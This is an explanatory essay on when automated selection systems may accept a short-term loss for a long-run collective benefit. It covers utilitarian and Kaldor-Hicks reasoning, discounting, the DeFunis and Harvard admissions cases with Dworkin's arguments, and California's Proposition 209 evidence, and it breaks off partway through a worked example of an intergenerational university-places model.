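# Accepting short-term losses in automated decisions for the sake of long-run collective benefit

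## How a loss now can be a gain later

Banks, employers, universities and hospitals use software to help decide who gets something scarce. Usually, a statistical model fitted to past cases estimates each applicant's chance of success, such as repaying a loan or finishing a degree, and the institution selects those with the highest estimates. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, observes that many people regard this predicted-best rule as plain meritocracy, since applicants with similar predicted performance get similar treatment.

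An institution can also deliberately depart from the ranking, giving up some success it could expect today for a later benefit that it expects will mostly go to other people. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, can justify this trade when the later benefit is large enough. Their critics reply that the loss falls on particular people, who may never have agreed to it.

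### Ten applicants and three places

Suppose an employer has three vacancies and ten applicants, and its model puts the top five applicants' chances of success at 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.74. Under the predicted-best rule, the employer hires the first three and can expect 0.92 + 0.88 + 0.85 = 2.65 successes. If it gives the third job to the applicant ranked fifth instead, it can expect 0.92 + 0.88 + 0.74 = 2.54. The short-term loss is 0.11 of a success per round, or eleven good hires in every hundred rounds. If the employer made the switch to satisfy a fairness requirement, economists would call the lost share, 0.11 out of 2.65 or about 4 per cent, the price of fairness.

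The applicant ranked third is the displaced person: someone who would have had the job under the predicted-best rule and now does not. That applicant loses a whole job, and the applicant ranked fifth gains one. The figure of 0.11 measures only the difference to the employer's results, so a departure that looks trivial in the accounts can be a serious matter for one person. (The applicant ranked fourth may also feel hard done by, having a better score than the person hired, but would have had no job under either policy.)

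The employer can calculate the loss before anyone starts work, provided the model's estimates are right on average, which distinguishes it from a mistake. If the two applicants' outcomes are independent, the switch will turn out better than the predicted-best choice in about 11 rounds out of 100, when the fifth-ranked applicant succeeds and the third would have failed. It will turn out worse in about 22 rounds and make no difference in the other 67. Nobody can know in advance which kind of round this is, but the switch is about twice as likely to turn out worse as better.

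*Types of Utilitarianism*, by Richard Yetter Chappell and co-authors, illustrates the same distinction with a doctor who treats a chronic runny nose with a drug that cures one patient in a hundred and kills the rest. The patient happens to recover, which is the best possible outcome, but the decision was still reckless. By the same reasoning, a lucky hire does not justify an employer's departure from the ranking. The departure has to be justified by what the employer could reasonably expect when it chose.

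### The utilitarian argument

Applied to allocation, the argument runs as follows.

1. An institution ought to choose whatever leads to the greatest total well-being.
2. Gains to some people and losses to others belong in one sum, in which a given amount of well-being counts the same whoever has it.
3. People who live or apply later count in that sum as much as people who apply today.
4. In this case, departing from the predicted-best rule brings a later gain larger than the present loss.

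So the institution ought to depart from the rule.

The first three premises are moral claims, while the fourth is a factual claim and usually a forecast. Someone who accepts the first three can therefore still reject the conclusion in a given case because the fourth is false. The first premise also means that the sum counts well-being rather than successful hires. If the third-ranked applicant has two other offers and the fifth has been out of work for a year, switching to the fifth may raise total well-being immediately, even without a later gain. The harder cases are those where the switch lowers total well-being now and only later gains can make up for the loss.

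In *A Theory of Justice*, the best-known modern critique of utilitarianism, Rawls (1999) explains why the view is initially plausible. A sensible person weighs losses and gains across a whole life and accepts a sacrifice this year for a larger advantage later. It seems natural that a society should do the same across all its members. Rawls then argues against extending this reasoning from one person's life to many people's lives.

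Economists often prefer the Pareto standard, which avoids the second premise. A change is a Pareto improvement if it leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. The switch from third to fifth fails this standard unless the displaced applicant later gains enough from it to make up for the lost job. With a fixed number of places, every departure from the ranking displaces someone, so a strict Pareto standard would rule out nearly all such departures.

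In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* explains it with Kaldor's own example, the 1846 repeal of the English Corn Laws, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. The repeal counts as an improvement if the gainers could have fully compensated the landowners and still been better off. Kaldor thought that whether the landowners should actually receive the money was a political question on which an economist, as such, had little to say.

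In the hiring case, suppose the displaced applicant would need £20,000 to be no worse off and the employer £3,000, while the fifth-ranked applicant and the later beneficiaries would together pay up to £35,000 for the change. The change passes with £12,000 to spare. It would be a true Pareto improvement if the beneficiaries actually paid the compensation, but it passes even if the displaced applicant receives nothing.

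Like the utilitarian argument, the Kaldor-Hicks test therefore lets one person's gain outweigh another's loss, but it compares goods or money rather than well-being. This lets economists avoid measuring happiness, but it also lets people with more money outbid people with less, regardless of who has the greater need. Feldman reports that Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the test can also contradict itself. When a change raises the quantity of one good and lowers that of another, both the change and its reversal can pass the test.

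### Where the later gain comes from

One source of later gains is learning. Suppose a firm has always hired from a few familiar colleges, and 70 per cent of those hires succeed. It has seen so few people from other colleges that its model's estimate for them, 60 per cent, is only a guess. Exploitation means choosing what looks best on present evidence, which here is hiring from the familiar colleges. Exploration means hiring some people from the others, partly to find out how good they are.

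If the guess is right, fifty exploratory hires produce five fewer successes. If the true rate is 80 per cent, a firm that never explores misses a hundred successes in every thousand hires. It will not discover this, because it sees outcomes only for the people it selects, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. Computer scientists use the word regret for how far a system's total results fall short of what it would have achieved by always making the choice that is actually best. Regret can differ from short-term loss, since each exploratory hire carries a predicted loss of 0.10 but adds nothing to the firm's regret if the true rate is 80 per cent.

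A loss now can also lead to a later gain because a place or a loan changes the person who gets it, or that person's children. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) models a lender that uses its initial data to balance its own losses against fairness to two groups of applicants. The loans then change the applicants, who may use the money for training and get a raise, or may end up with a debt they cannot repay. The paper examines whether the chosen balance is still a good one when the same applicants return.

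Sometimes a policy that gave more weight to fairness would have left the lender better off with no loss of fairness. In the version of the model where fairness means helping the worse-off group, this happens if accepting that group's members at the lender's break-even point leaves them cheaper to serve than rejecting them would. That version never lowers either group's acceptance rate, so no one has to be displaced, and the present loss falls on the lender and any borrower who defaults.

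Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a lender whose losses depend only on the accuracy of its decisions can lose less because applicants have become less creditworthy, since clearly bad risks are easy to classify. In that case, a later gain for the lender is not evidence that anyone else has benefited.

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, reach a related result for a decision-maker that repeatedly selects people. Their fairness requirement limits the gap between two groups' average scores after the decision. In a single round, meeting it can cost nearly all of the decision-maker's profit, even when the groups start out almost identical. Over many rounds, the cost can be low if the decision-maker follows what they call an investment policy, which prioritizes raising scores. Both teams also ran their models on real credit scores,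 but each model still relies on an assumption about how a score changes after a repayment or a default, and premise 4 depends on that assumption.

The remaining route works through later applicants rather than the recipients themselves. People decide how much to spend on their own training partly by guessing whether it will benefit them. If young people from a town believe that no local firm will hire them, they have little reason to take an expensive course. Once firms start hiring from the town, the course becomes more worthwhile, and the next group of applicants may arrive better qualified, although the firms' first hires cost them something. The effect can also run the other way. If applicants come to expect a lower bar, some will prepare less.

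### Discounting

The benefits arrive later than the loss, sometimes by decades, so whether there is a net gain depends on how much a later benefit is worth now. The usual method is to multiply the benefit by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for each period of delay. Suppose the switch from third to fifth loses 0.11 of a success today and gains 0.20 of a success in ten years. With a yearly factor of 0.95, the later gain is worth 0.20 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.12 now, which is more than the loss. With a factor of 0.90, it is worth 0.20 × 0.90¹⁰ = 0.07, which is less than the loss. The break-even factor is about 0.94. Longer delays require larger benefits, and at 0.95 a benefit that reaches the recipient's children in twenty-five years must be 3.6 times the present loss to offset it.

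In *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020), Dallas Card and Noah Smith include this factor in a general formula for judging actions by their consequences. A factor of 0 means that only immediate results matter, and a factor of 1 means that every future moment matters equally. Card and Smith doubt there is any good reason to discount moral value merely because it lies in the future, though they accept that consequences further off are harder to predict.

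Only one of these two grounds for discounting fits the third premise. A utilitarian who thinks later people count fully cannot give their well-being less weight because they live later, but can allow for the chance that the benefit never comes. If there is a one in twenty chance each year that a new manager scraps the scheme, the arithmetic is the same as with a yearly discount factor of 0.95. The discount is then justified by a fact about managers, which somebody could check.

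### Consent, distribution and who pays

When a firm passes over an applicant so that it can learn from hiring someone else, it doesn't ask the applicant to agree and usually doesn't explain the reason. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) notes that people choose some sacrifices for themselves, such as going to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, but denies that anyone may force a sacrifice on one person for the good of others. Medical researchers deal with this problem through informed consent, the patient's agreement after a doctor has explained the risks. Hiring and lending have no regular equivalent. However, Nozick objects to force, and it is doubtful that a private employer forces anything on an applicant by preferring another. His objection applies more strongly to a public university or a state that makes such choices compulsory.

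Another objection is that for the utilitarian, as Rawls puts it, how the total is shared out does not matter "except indirectly." A policy that took places from poor applicants to bring slightly larger benefits to comfortable ones would be as acceptable as one that did the reverse. Utilitarians can soften this objection by pointing out that a given sum of money does more for a poor person than for a rich one, but then only a fact about money protects the poor applicant, and the distribution itself still has no weight. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a community can also be better off by becoming more just, even if its average welfare does not rise.

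A prudent person who accepts a loss now also gets the later benefit, but when an applicant is displaced, the benefit goes to someone else. This is the objection from the separateness of persons. Rawls concludes that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." Nozick argues that there is no social entity that makes a sacrifice for its own good, only individual people, one of whom has been used by others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, contractualists, who ask whether each person affected could reasonably reject a principle, draw on the same idea when they deny that many people's small burdens can together outweigh one person's large burden.

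Chappell and co-authors reply to these critics in *Separateness of Persons* that the later beneficiaries are separate individuals too, each with only one life, and that it is not obvious why the displaced person should have a veto over them. Anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need already accepts that one person may bear a cost for another. They add that a utilitarian can still regret the loss for the displaced person's own sake while judging it worth accepting.

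The tax example defeats the absolute form of the objection, and Rawls's own theory often demands uncompensated sacrifices from the wealthy. The example is less useful against a narrower form, because a tax takes part of many people's income in proportion to what they have, while the switch takes an entire job from one applicant without considering that applicant's wealth.

Another of their replies is based on what people would accept before knowing their own rank. Someone equally likely to be any of the ten applicants has a three in ten chance of a job under either policy, and may also gain from the later benefit. This is an ex ante defence, based on each person's prospects beforehand. The third-ranked applicant has still lost ex post, judged by what happens to each person in the end. Real applicants also usually know more about where they stand.

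### Card and Smith on consequences and fairness

Machine learning researchers have mostly approached fairness through formal criteria, such as equal acceptance rates for two groups. Card and Smith use consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, to show how much these criteria leave out. Even the criteria based on outcomes include only the immediate effects on the people who receive a decision, which amounts to a discount factor of 0 for future effects. Equal access to credit might transform a neighbourhood, or it might lead to speculative borrowing and ruin, and comparing acceptance rates at the time of the decision does not distinguish between these outcomes. The two papers on lending support this argument, since in both models a policy's merits change once its long-term effects have occurred.

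Card and Smith criticize consequentialism itself almost as strongly. There is no agreed way to compare two people's well-being, let alone estimate that of future societies, and a single total doesn't show how well-being is distributed. They note that philosophers who claimed an impartial view of what is good for everyone have often been blind to harms such as colonialism. Because they consider choosing a measure of value "fundamentally a political act", they think a wide range of people should have a say in it. They still think the future matters morally and that designers should take account of it. But because distant consequences are so hard to predict, they ask for "a high standard" before any policy places a definite burden on people now for the sake of a possible gain.

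Card and Smith are most doubtful about randomising in order to learn, for example by granting some loans at random to see who repays. They see some appeal in the idea that people have a duty to improve their knowledge as well as act on what they already believe, but somebody has to decide how much loss now the knowledge is worth. Learning by trial and error has worked well in games and online advertising, where the environment is stable, the possible actions are few, the measure of success is clear and data are plentiful. Card and Smith expect none of this to hold in most areas of policy. Lending people money they cannot repay, so that a bank can learn from the default, can also seriously harm them.

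They make an exception for clinical trials because doctors and patients broadly agree on the aim, a finding about one group of patients will probably hold for others, and there are established safeguards for participants. These arguments rest on general features of each field, and the fields differ more than the contrast between medicine and social policy suggests. A firm deciding whom to interview has only a few possible actions and soon learns whom it would want to hire. In these respects it is closer to advertising than to, say, criminal justice, but it has none of medicine's safeguards.

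## Law school places and predicted grades

In 1971 the University of Washington Law School ranked its applicants with a formula that predicted their first-year grades, but departed from the ranking to admit more students from four minority groups. Marco DeFunis, a white applicant the school rejected, sued. His case reached the US Supreme Court, and Ronald Dworkin used it to argue that a university may make one person bear a loss for the sake of a better society, provided the loss meets certain conditions.

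### The formula and the exceptions

The school had about 150 places and received 1,601 applications. The opinions that the U.S. Supreme Court published in 1974 explain how it chose. For each applicant the admissions committee calculated

predicted average = 51.3 + 3.4751 × college grades + 0.0159 × admission test + 0.0456 × writing test

The grades came from the last two years of college, on a four-point scale. The admission test ran from 200 to 800 and the writing test from 20 to 80. DeFunis had a grade average of 3.71, a mean admission test score of 582 and a mean writing score of 61, which gave him a predicted average of 76.23. He had taken the admission test three times, and his last score, 668, was in the top 7 per cent nationally, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument. If the school had counted only that attempt, his predicted average would have been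 above 77.

The school admitted everyone with a predicted grade above 78 and 93 of the 105 applicants between 77 and 78. The committee's chairman could reject anyone below 74.5 without consulting the other members. Committee members read and compared the files in between, and the school admitted 53 of the 169 applicants between 76 and 77.

The committee separately considered applicants who described themselves as Black, Chicano (Mexican American), American Indian or Filipino. The chairman did not screen out their files, and the committee compared them only with one another and gave less weight to the predicted average. It offered places to 37, of whom 18 enrolled. Thirty-six of the 37 had lower predicted averages than DeFunis, and 30 were below 74.5. The dean testified that the school admitted only applicants with a reasonable chance of succeeding. Because the dean also conceded that the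 minority students, as a group, were less likely to succeed than the others, the school was knowingly accepting a short-term loss.

It made exceptions for other people too. Justice William Douglas counted 48 successful non-minority applicants with lower averages than DeFunis, including 23 veterans returning from military service. (The Supreme Court of Washington's *DeFunis v. Odegaard* (1973) gives the number as 38.)

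The programme may not have displaced DeFunis. The school made 275 offers to fill its 150 places, because many applicants went elsewhere. It had 161 applicants with averages above 77 and 169 with averages between 76 and 77. If those 169 were evenly spread, about 290 people had a better average than he did, so a school that strictly followed the formula might have stopped making offers just before it reached him. The committee had also read his file and put him in the lowest quarter of its waiting list. Eighteen minority students enrolled, so the programme left about 18 fewer places for other applicants, but some 300 rejected applicants with averages between 75 and 77 could each believe that one of those places should have been theirs.

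### How the courts dealt with the claim

DeFunis relied on the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids states from denying anyone equal protection of the laws. The trial judge agreed with him and ordered the school to admit him. In 1973 the state's highest court reversed that decision.

Because the policy classified people by race, the Supreme Court of Washington required the school to show that it was necessary to achieve a compelling public purpose. The school's good intentions did not persuade the judges to apply an easier test, since the policy was "certainly not benign with respect to non-minority students who are displaced by it." They found compelling purposes in integrating the law school, preparing all its students for the society they would work in, and training more minority lawyers, prosecutors and judges. They also considered improving earlier schooling until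 minority applicants could compete on the same criteria, which would have displaced nobody. They thought this too slow, because law schools still had very few minority students eighteen years after the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in Brown v. Board of Education.

DeFunis had meanwhile stayed in law school under court orders, and he was about to finish when the US Supreme Court took up the case. In 1974 five of the nine justices declared it moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute, because he would get his degree whatever they decided. Only Douglas wrote about the merits. He thought a state may not prefer one race to another, but he also suspected that the admission test favoured the dominant culture, and he wanted a new trial. He also noticed the selective labels problem. He wrote that most students who scored in the bottom fifth on the test ranked above the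 bottom fifth in law school, and that "no one knows" how many of the people rejected for their scores would have done well.

### Dworkin's defence of the school

Dworkin defended the programme in The New York Review of Books in February 1976. He argued that DeFunis had no right to a law school place, since a state need not run a law school at all, and no right to have the school choose by intelligence alone. Law schools prefer clever applicants because the public is better off with clever lawyers, not to reward cleverness. Washington also preferred veterans, and neither DeFunis nor his supporters objected. If Dworkin is right, the predicted-best rule is itself a policy for the collective good, and a school that departs from it is replacing one such policy with another.

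DeFunis did have a right to equality, but Dworkin thinks people confuse two things under that name. Equal treatment means getting the same share of something as everyone else, as when each citizen gets one vote. Treatment as an equal means having one's interests weighed with the same concern and respect as anyone else's. Suppose a parent has one dose of a drug and two sick children, one dying and the other uncomfortable. Tossing a coin to decide who gets the drug would not show the children equal concern, even though it would give them equal chances. Dworkin holds that treatment as an equal is the basic right and that it only sometimes requires equal shares. It may require them in elementary schooling, which people can hardly do without, but not in legal education.

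The school therefore had to take DeFunis's possible loss seriously, but it could still decide that other considerations outweighed it. Any admission standard disadvantages some applicants, as a test of intelligence disadvantages the less intelligent. Dworkin accepts such a disadvantage if it is reasonable to expect the community's gain to exceed the loss, and if no other policy offers roughly the same gain without a comparable disadvantage. He thought the school could plausibly expect better legal services for Black communities, better classroom discussion, more Black applicants who met the ordinary standard, and a narrower gap in wealth and power between racial groups.

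His example of a policy that fails is a law school that picks a few middle-class students by lot and charges them double tuition to pay for scholarships. If the school needs $100,000 and a hundred students could afford to pay more, it could charge ten of them an extra $10,000 each or all hundred an extra $1,000 each. Since both raise the same amount, the heavy burden on the ten is unnecessary, and the lottery violates their right to treatment as equals even though everyone had the same chance of being picked. The school cannot divide a seat in this way, so admitting one applicant means turning another away.

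### Why the same argument fails for Texas

So far the argument seems to justify too much. In the 1940s the University of Texas refused to admit Heman Sweatt to its law school because he was Black and state law reserved the school for whites. The US Supreme Court ruled for him in 1950, finding that the separate law school Texas had set up for Black students was not equal to the white one. Dworkin imagines an unprejudiced Texas admissions committee that reasons as Washington did. In his example, firms serving the state's booming businesses could not hire Black lawyers, however skilful, because they would lose their clients, and alumni would stop giving money if the school admitted a Black student. Excluding Sweatt might then have done more good than harm.

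Dworkin replies that a community can be better off in a utilitarian sense, because its welfare rises, or in an ideal sense, because it becomes more just. Washington could argue both that more Black lawyers would ease racial tension, which benefits nearly everyone, and that a more equal society is better in itself. Texas could hardly say that segregation made it more just, so it had only the utilitarian argument.

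That argument has a flaw when welfare means the satisfaction of people's preferences, as many economists define it. Some preferences are personal, about what one gets oneself, and others are external, about what other people should get. Suppose a hospital has one dose of medicine, which a Black patient wants with a strength of 10 and a white patient, who is less ill, wants with a strength of 6. If only those two preferences count, the Black patient gets it. But if five healthy racists each have a preference of strength 1 that the white patient get it, the white patient's total rises to 11. The sicker patient then loses the medicine because other people think less of him, so a calculation that seemed to count everyone equally no longer does.

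Dworkin concludes that external preferences must not be used to outweigh anyone's loss. He would exclude even kindly ones, because if a swimmer's neighbours want a pool for the swimmer's sake, the swimmer's own preference is counted twice. Every argument for excluding Sweatt fails this test, because it depended on white clients, alumni or students wanting Black people kept out. The test also rules out arguments that look purely commercial, such as the claim that segregated factories are more efficient, when they are more efficient only because the workers are prejudiced. Some of Washington's arguments also rely on external preferences, such as some Black clients' wish for Black lawyers, but Dworkin thought the others might be sufficient. The ideal argument does not count preferences at all.

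This applies to the predicted-best rule as well as to departures from it. If a Texas firm in 1946 had ranked candidates by the fees they would bring in, an accurate model would have put Black lawyers near the bottom because clients were prejudiced against them. A school or firm that ignored such a ranking would have a justification in Dworkin's terms even without any later benefit.

### Objections to Dworkin

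In July 1976 The New York Review of Books printed two replies. Glen Bell, a lawyer for a Canadian indigenous organisation, complained that Dworkin asked only for a plausible benefit, when the programme might just as plausibly do nothing for legal services or create an educated elite that preyed on poorer Black people. Bell wanted those who treat people unequally to prove their case on the balance of probabilities. Dworkin answered that every admissions policy treats people unequally, so neither side can claim to be the default. He agreed, however, that a school is wrong to adopt a preference unless it is satisfied that the policy will more likely than not improve racial equality.

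This safeguard is weaker than the high standard Card and Smith ask for, because Dworkin lets the institution judge its own forecast and requires only that it believe the forecast in good faith. He has a point that test scores alone should not decide admissions by default. But a school that knows its preference will deny about 18 people a place, and only hopes for the benefits, should at least check later whether the benefits arrived.

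In the other reply, Michael Winger could not see how an ideal argument differed from an external preference, since both are opinions about what other people should get. Dworkin answered that an official who uses an ideal argument claims that equality is good, while an official who counts external preferences claims only that most people think so. The popularity of equality is therefore not an argument for it either.

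DeBell (2006), in *Affirmative Action in Higher Education*, points out that a white supremacist also has an ideal of a just society, so Texas could have made an ideal argument after all. DeBell answers that such an ideal denies Black applicants equal concern and respect. This preserves Dworkin's conclusion, but the conclusion then rests mainly on the requirement of equal concern, and an argument does not become acceptable simply by being about ideals. DeBell also doubts whether anyone can separate the two sorts of preference in practice. Someone who wants to watch football in a large crowd wants something personally and also wants other people to come. Dworkin had admitted that the two are often inseparable, and took this as a reason to reject any utilitarian argument for burdening a group that suffers from widespread prejudice.

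### Why the cost should fall on a few applicants

Three years before Dworkin's essay, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published two papers on preferential hiring in one issue. In *Preferential Hiring*, Judith Jarvis Thomson defended universities that prefer Black or female candidates to equally qualified white men, as a way of making amends for past injustice. She granted that few of the men who lost jobs had personally wronged anyone, but held that they had profited from wrongs the community did. Her argument rests on past injustice, so it does not depend on a forecast of later benefits. The employer also loses nothing in the short term, because the candidates are equally good.

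Nagel (1973), in *Equal Treatment and Compensatory Discrimination*, defended preferences for less qualified candidates more cautiously. He thought that justice does not require them, but that they are not seriously unjust, because the system they depart from is already unjust. Even without deliberate barriers, a society that attaches large rewards to certain abilities gives some people much better lives than others, though they did little to deserve them. A candidate who loses out to a preference has therefore lost an advantage they were not strictly owed. This weakens the candidate's complaint, but it doesn't explain why that particular candidate should bear the loss.

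Critics of Thomson, among them Robert Simon, George Sher and Alan Goldman, argued that preferential hiring tends to help candidates with good credentials, who have probably suffered less than others from past injustice, and burdens young white men, who are among the least responsible for it. Bernard Boxill had argued in 1972 that simply receiving the benefits of injustice makes a person liable to compensate its victims, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Affirmative Action*. But if that is right, older people who have benefited throughout their careers owe more than a student applying for a first job.

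Martin Staniland, a rejected job applicant, made the same complaint from experience after Dworkin published a second article, about Allan Bakke, a white applicant to medical school. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Staniland said he had been refused an interview for a university post, explicitly because of his colour, after fourteen years in the field. He observed that such programmes almost never touch tenured professors, who have "put their investments beyond risk," and suggested reviewing senior posts as well as junior ones. Dworkin replied sympathetically and thought the university might have been unreasonable to refuse the interview, but he did not say why tenured professors should be exempt.

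Dworkin's tuition example gives Staniland's complaint more force than Dworkin allowed. A school cannot divide a seat, but it can often spread the loss among more people. Washington could have admitted a few more students, and Douglas noted that it apparently had room for DeFunis as well as everyone else. It could also have used public money to help displaced applicants study elsewhere, which would have spread the cost across taxpayers. The school could not have identified the 18 displaced applicants among several hundred people, but it could have made the offer to those highest on the waiting list. Douglas suggested that a school might fill its last 20 seats by lot. That would share the risk among more people, but someone would still bear the entire loss, as in Dworkin's tuition lottery. Under Dworkin's own second condition, the preference could be justified even if the school's failure to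 reduce the losses it imposed on others was not.

### Long-run benefit before the Supreme Court

Courts had to decide which later benefits could justify preferences, and how long a school could pursue them. In the Bakke case of 1978, the Supreme Court struck down a medical school's reservation of 16 of its 100 places, but Justice Lewis Powell's opinion allowed universities to consider race as one factor among many to achieve a diverse student body. John Robertson, another of Dworkin's correspondents in The New York Review of Books, had already doubted that preferences would be temporary. He argued that they would not end the poverty that made them necessary, and that any reason for starting them would also be a reason for keeping them.

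In Grutter v. Bollinger (2003), a majority accepted the University of Michigan Law School's use of race as part of an individual assessment of each applicant. The justices largely trusted the school's judgement that diversity would bring educational benefits. As DeBell notes, they also cited wider benefits, including the competitiveness of American businesses, the legitimacy of political leaders and the participation of all racial groups in civic life. They said they expected racial preferences to be unnecessary in twenty-five years, by 2028. In a companion case, the Court rejected Michigan's undergraduate system, which gave every minority applicant the same bonus.

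The Court changed course in Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), decided together with a case against the University of North Carolina. The universities had said that diversity would train future leaders, prepare graduates for a varied society and improve learning. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, called these goals commendable but too vague for a court to review, because nobody could say how many leaders a university had to train before it could stop, or how much worse the training would be without racial preferences. He also objected that when places are limited, a preference for some applicants necessarily disadvantages others. A lower court had found that Harvard's use of race reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1 per cent. Roberts added that the programmes had no "logical end point," because the universities proposed to continue until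 they judged that enough diversity existed without them.

These demands put a university in a difficult position, since a numerical racial target would have been precise enough to measure but would have looked like the quota the Court struck down in Bakke. They are still reasonable demands to make of anybody who imposes a loss now for a gain later. Washington's programme would have had trouble meeting them. The school thought minority students should make up 15 to 20 per cent of each class, and Douglas complained that it never explained why that share was right. The school also set no date for ending the programme.

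The 2023 ruling still governs university admissions in 2026. It binds public universities under the Constitution and, under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, private ones that take federal money. Washington's 1971 programme would be unlawful under it. Nine states had already banned racial preferences at their public universities, according to NBER's *Long-Term Effects of Affirmative Action Bans*. Universities may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, if they tie it to the applicant's character or abilities. They may also pursue similar ends without using race. In 2024 the Court declined to hear a challenge to a selective Virginia high school that had replaced its entrance exam with a system reserving places for each middle school. The Court never adopted Dworkin's ideal argument, that a more equal society is better in itself, as its ground for allowing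 preferences.

### California after Proposition 209

Economists can measure some of what the Court said it could not measure, because California ended racial preferences long before the national ruling. Voters passed Proposition 209 in November 1996, and it applied to students entering the state's public universities from autumn 1998. Until then, the campuses gave some applicants very large advantages. In one year, Berkeley guaranteed a place to anyone who scored at least 7,150 out of 8,000 on an index of school grades and test scores, but required only 6,500 from Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants.

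Bleemer (2021), in *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209*, followed everyone who applied to the University of California as a first-year student from 1994 to 2002, using national college records and California wage data up to 2017. The main estimates compare applicants from 1996–97 with those from 1998–99. Bleemer subtracted the change in outcomes among white and Asian applicants from the change among minority applicants with similar grades and test scores, allowing for differences between high schools. This is meant to remove trends that affected everyone, such as growing competition for places.

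| Outcome for minority applicants | Change after the ban |
|---|---|
| Enrolled at Berkeley, Los Angeles or San Diego | 7.6 percentage points lower |
| Completed a bachelor's degree (lowest quarter by index) | 4.3 points lower |
| Completed a science, technology, engineering or mathematics degree | 1.0 point lower |
| Completed a graduate degree | 1.3 points lower |
| Average yearly wages between ages 24 and 34 | about 5 per cent lower |

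These averages include many applicants whose choice of college did not change, so the effect on those who did lose a place was probably larger. The fall in bachelor's degrees among minority applicants as a whole was small enough to be due to chance. The fall in wages came from Hispanic applicants. Bleemer found no clear fall among Black applicants, but there were fewer of them, so that estimate is less certain. The evidence of a fall in law degrees was weak. About 1,150 fewer Black and Hispanic students a year applied to the university, and almost 80 per cent of them would probably have got into at least one campus.

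To estimate how much preferences had harmed applicants who did not receive them, Bleemer looked at 6,086 white and Asian applicants to Berkeley from 1996 and 1997 whose scores were close to the threshold for guaranteed admission. Nearly all of those just above it got in, compared with only about half of those just below. Because a few test points separated the two groups, any large difference in their later lives would probably be an effect of admission. Bleemer found no measurable difference in graduate study or in earnings in their early thirties, although the margins of error don't rule out a moderate benefit from admission. Most of those who were rejected had similarly good alternatives, such as UCLA, UC San Diego or a university in another state.

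Bleemer concludes that preferences benefited the people they helped more than they harmed the people they displaced, and presents this as a gain in Kaldor–Hicks efficiency. However, Bleemer estimates the gains and losses with different methods, and white and Asian applicants near Berkeley's threshold may not be typical of everyone displaced. The wage estimates are also less certain than the enrolment estimates, because minority applicants' relative wages were already declining before the ban. Bleemer corrects for this by measuring each person's place in the wage distribution of Californian graduates from the same ethnic group, and still finds a drop in 1998.

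The finding partly answers the complaint about who bears the loss, because losing a place does less harm when the next-best place is nearly as good. The Supreme Court of Washington had doubted that the law school deprived DeFunis of a legal education by rejecting him. A displaced applicant with no comparable alternative would have a much stronger complaint. The California record is also relevant to whether the university could have achieved the same gain without displacing anyone. From 1998 the university ran outreach programmes in high schools where most pupils came from minority groups, and wound them down after 2001, with little evidence that they had worked.

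Arcidiacono, Aucejo and colleagues (2014), in *Affirmative action and university fit*, had reached a different conclusion about the same ban. Minority students' graduation rates at the university rose by 4.35 percentage points after it, and they attributed 18 per cent of the rise to a better match between students and campuses. This supports the "mismatch" hypothesis that preferences harm some of the people they are meant to help by putting them on courses that are too hard. Bleemer attributes the result to their data, which recorded grades and test scores only roughly, and reports that it disappears when exact scores are used. Bleemer also found that minority students' grades and persistence in introductory science courses did not improve after the ban, even though their classmates' test scores were now closer to their own. Bleemer's account is more convincing because it uses more precise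 data on the same students.

The effects may differ elsewhere. Antman, Duncan and Lovenheim (2024) studied bans across several states in *The Long-Run Impacts of Banning Affirmative Action in US Higher Education* and found that the bans widened racial gaps in degrees and earnings among women. Among men the results varied by state, and some estimates suggested that Black men did better in the labour market after a ban.

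## University places over many generations

Bleemer's wage records end in 2017, before most of the Californian applicants had children old enough for university. If a degree also helps graduates' children, the records miss part of a preference's benefit. The computer scientists Hoda Heidari and Jon Kleinberg modelled this effect on children in *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* (2021). In their model, a planner allocates university places in every generation and aims only to maximise the number of successes over time, with no separate goal of equality. Even so, the planner sometimes chooses an applicant from a disadvantaged family over one from an advantaged family whose chance of success is slightly higher.

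### How the model works

The population has a disadvantaged group, D, and an advantaged group, A. Each person has an ability *a* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a child's ability does not depend on the parent's. The university has places for a share α of each generation, and only people with places can succeed. A member of D who gets a place succeeds with probability σa, and a member of A with probability σa + τ. σ measures how much ability matters, and τ measures how much an advantaged background adds, for instance through better schools or family money.

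If a member of D succeeds, that person's children start in A. Everyone else's children start in the same group as their parents. The planner adds up the successes in all generations, multiplying those in the next generation by a discount factor γ, those in the one after by γ², and so on.

A success in A and a success in D count equally in the generation where they happen, but the success in D also moves a family into the group that makes better use of places. The predicted-best rule does not account for this.

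### One million people and 100,000 places

Suppose there are 100,000 places for a million people, half in group A and half in group D, and that σ = 0.8 and τ = 0.2. The most able fifth of A, with abilities from 0.8 to 1, have chances of success between 0.84 and 1. The most able member of D has a chance of only 0.80, so the predicted-best rule gives every place to that fifth of A. Their average chance of success is 0.92, so 92,000 of them succeed.

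Now suppose the planner moves 10,000 places, once, to the ablest members of D.

- The 10,000 members of A who lose their places have abilities between 0.80 and 0.82. Their average chance was 0.848, so the move costs 8,480 successes.
- The 10,000 members of D who gain places have abilities between 0.98 and 1. Their average chance is 0.792, so the move gains 7,920 successes.
- The short-term loss is 560 successes, or 0.6 per cent of the total.

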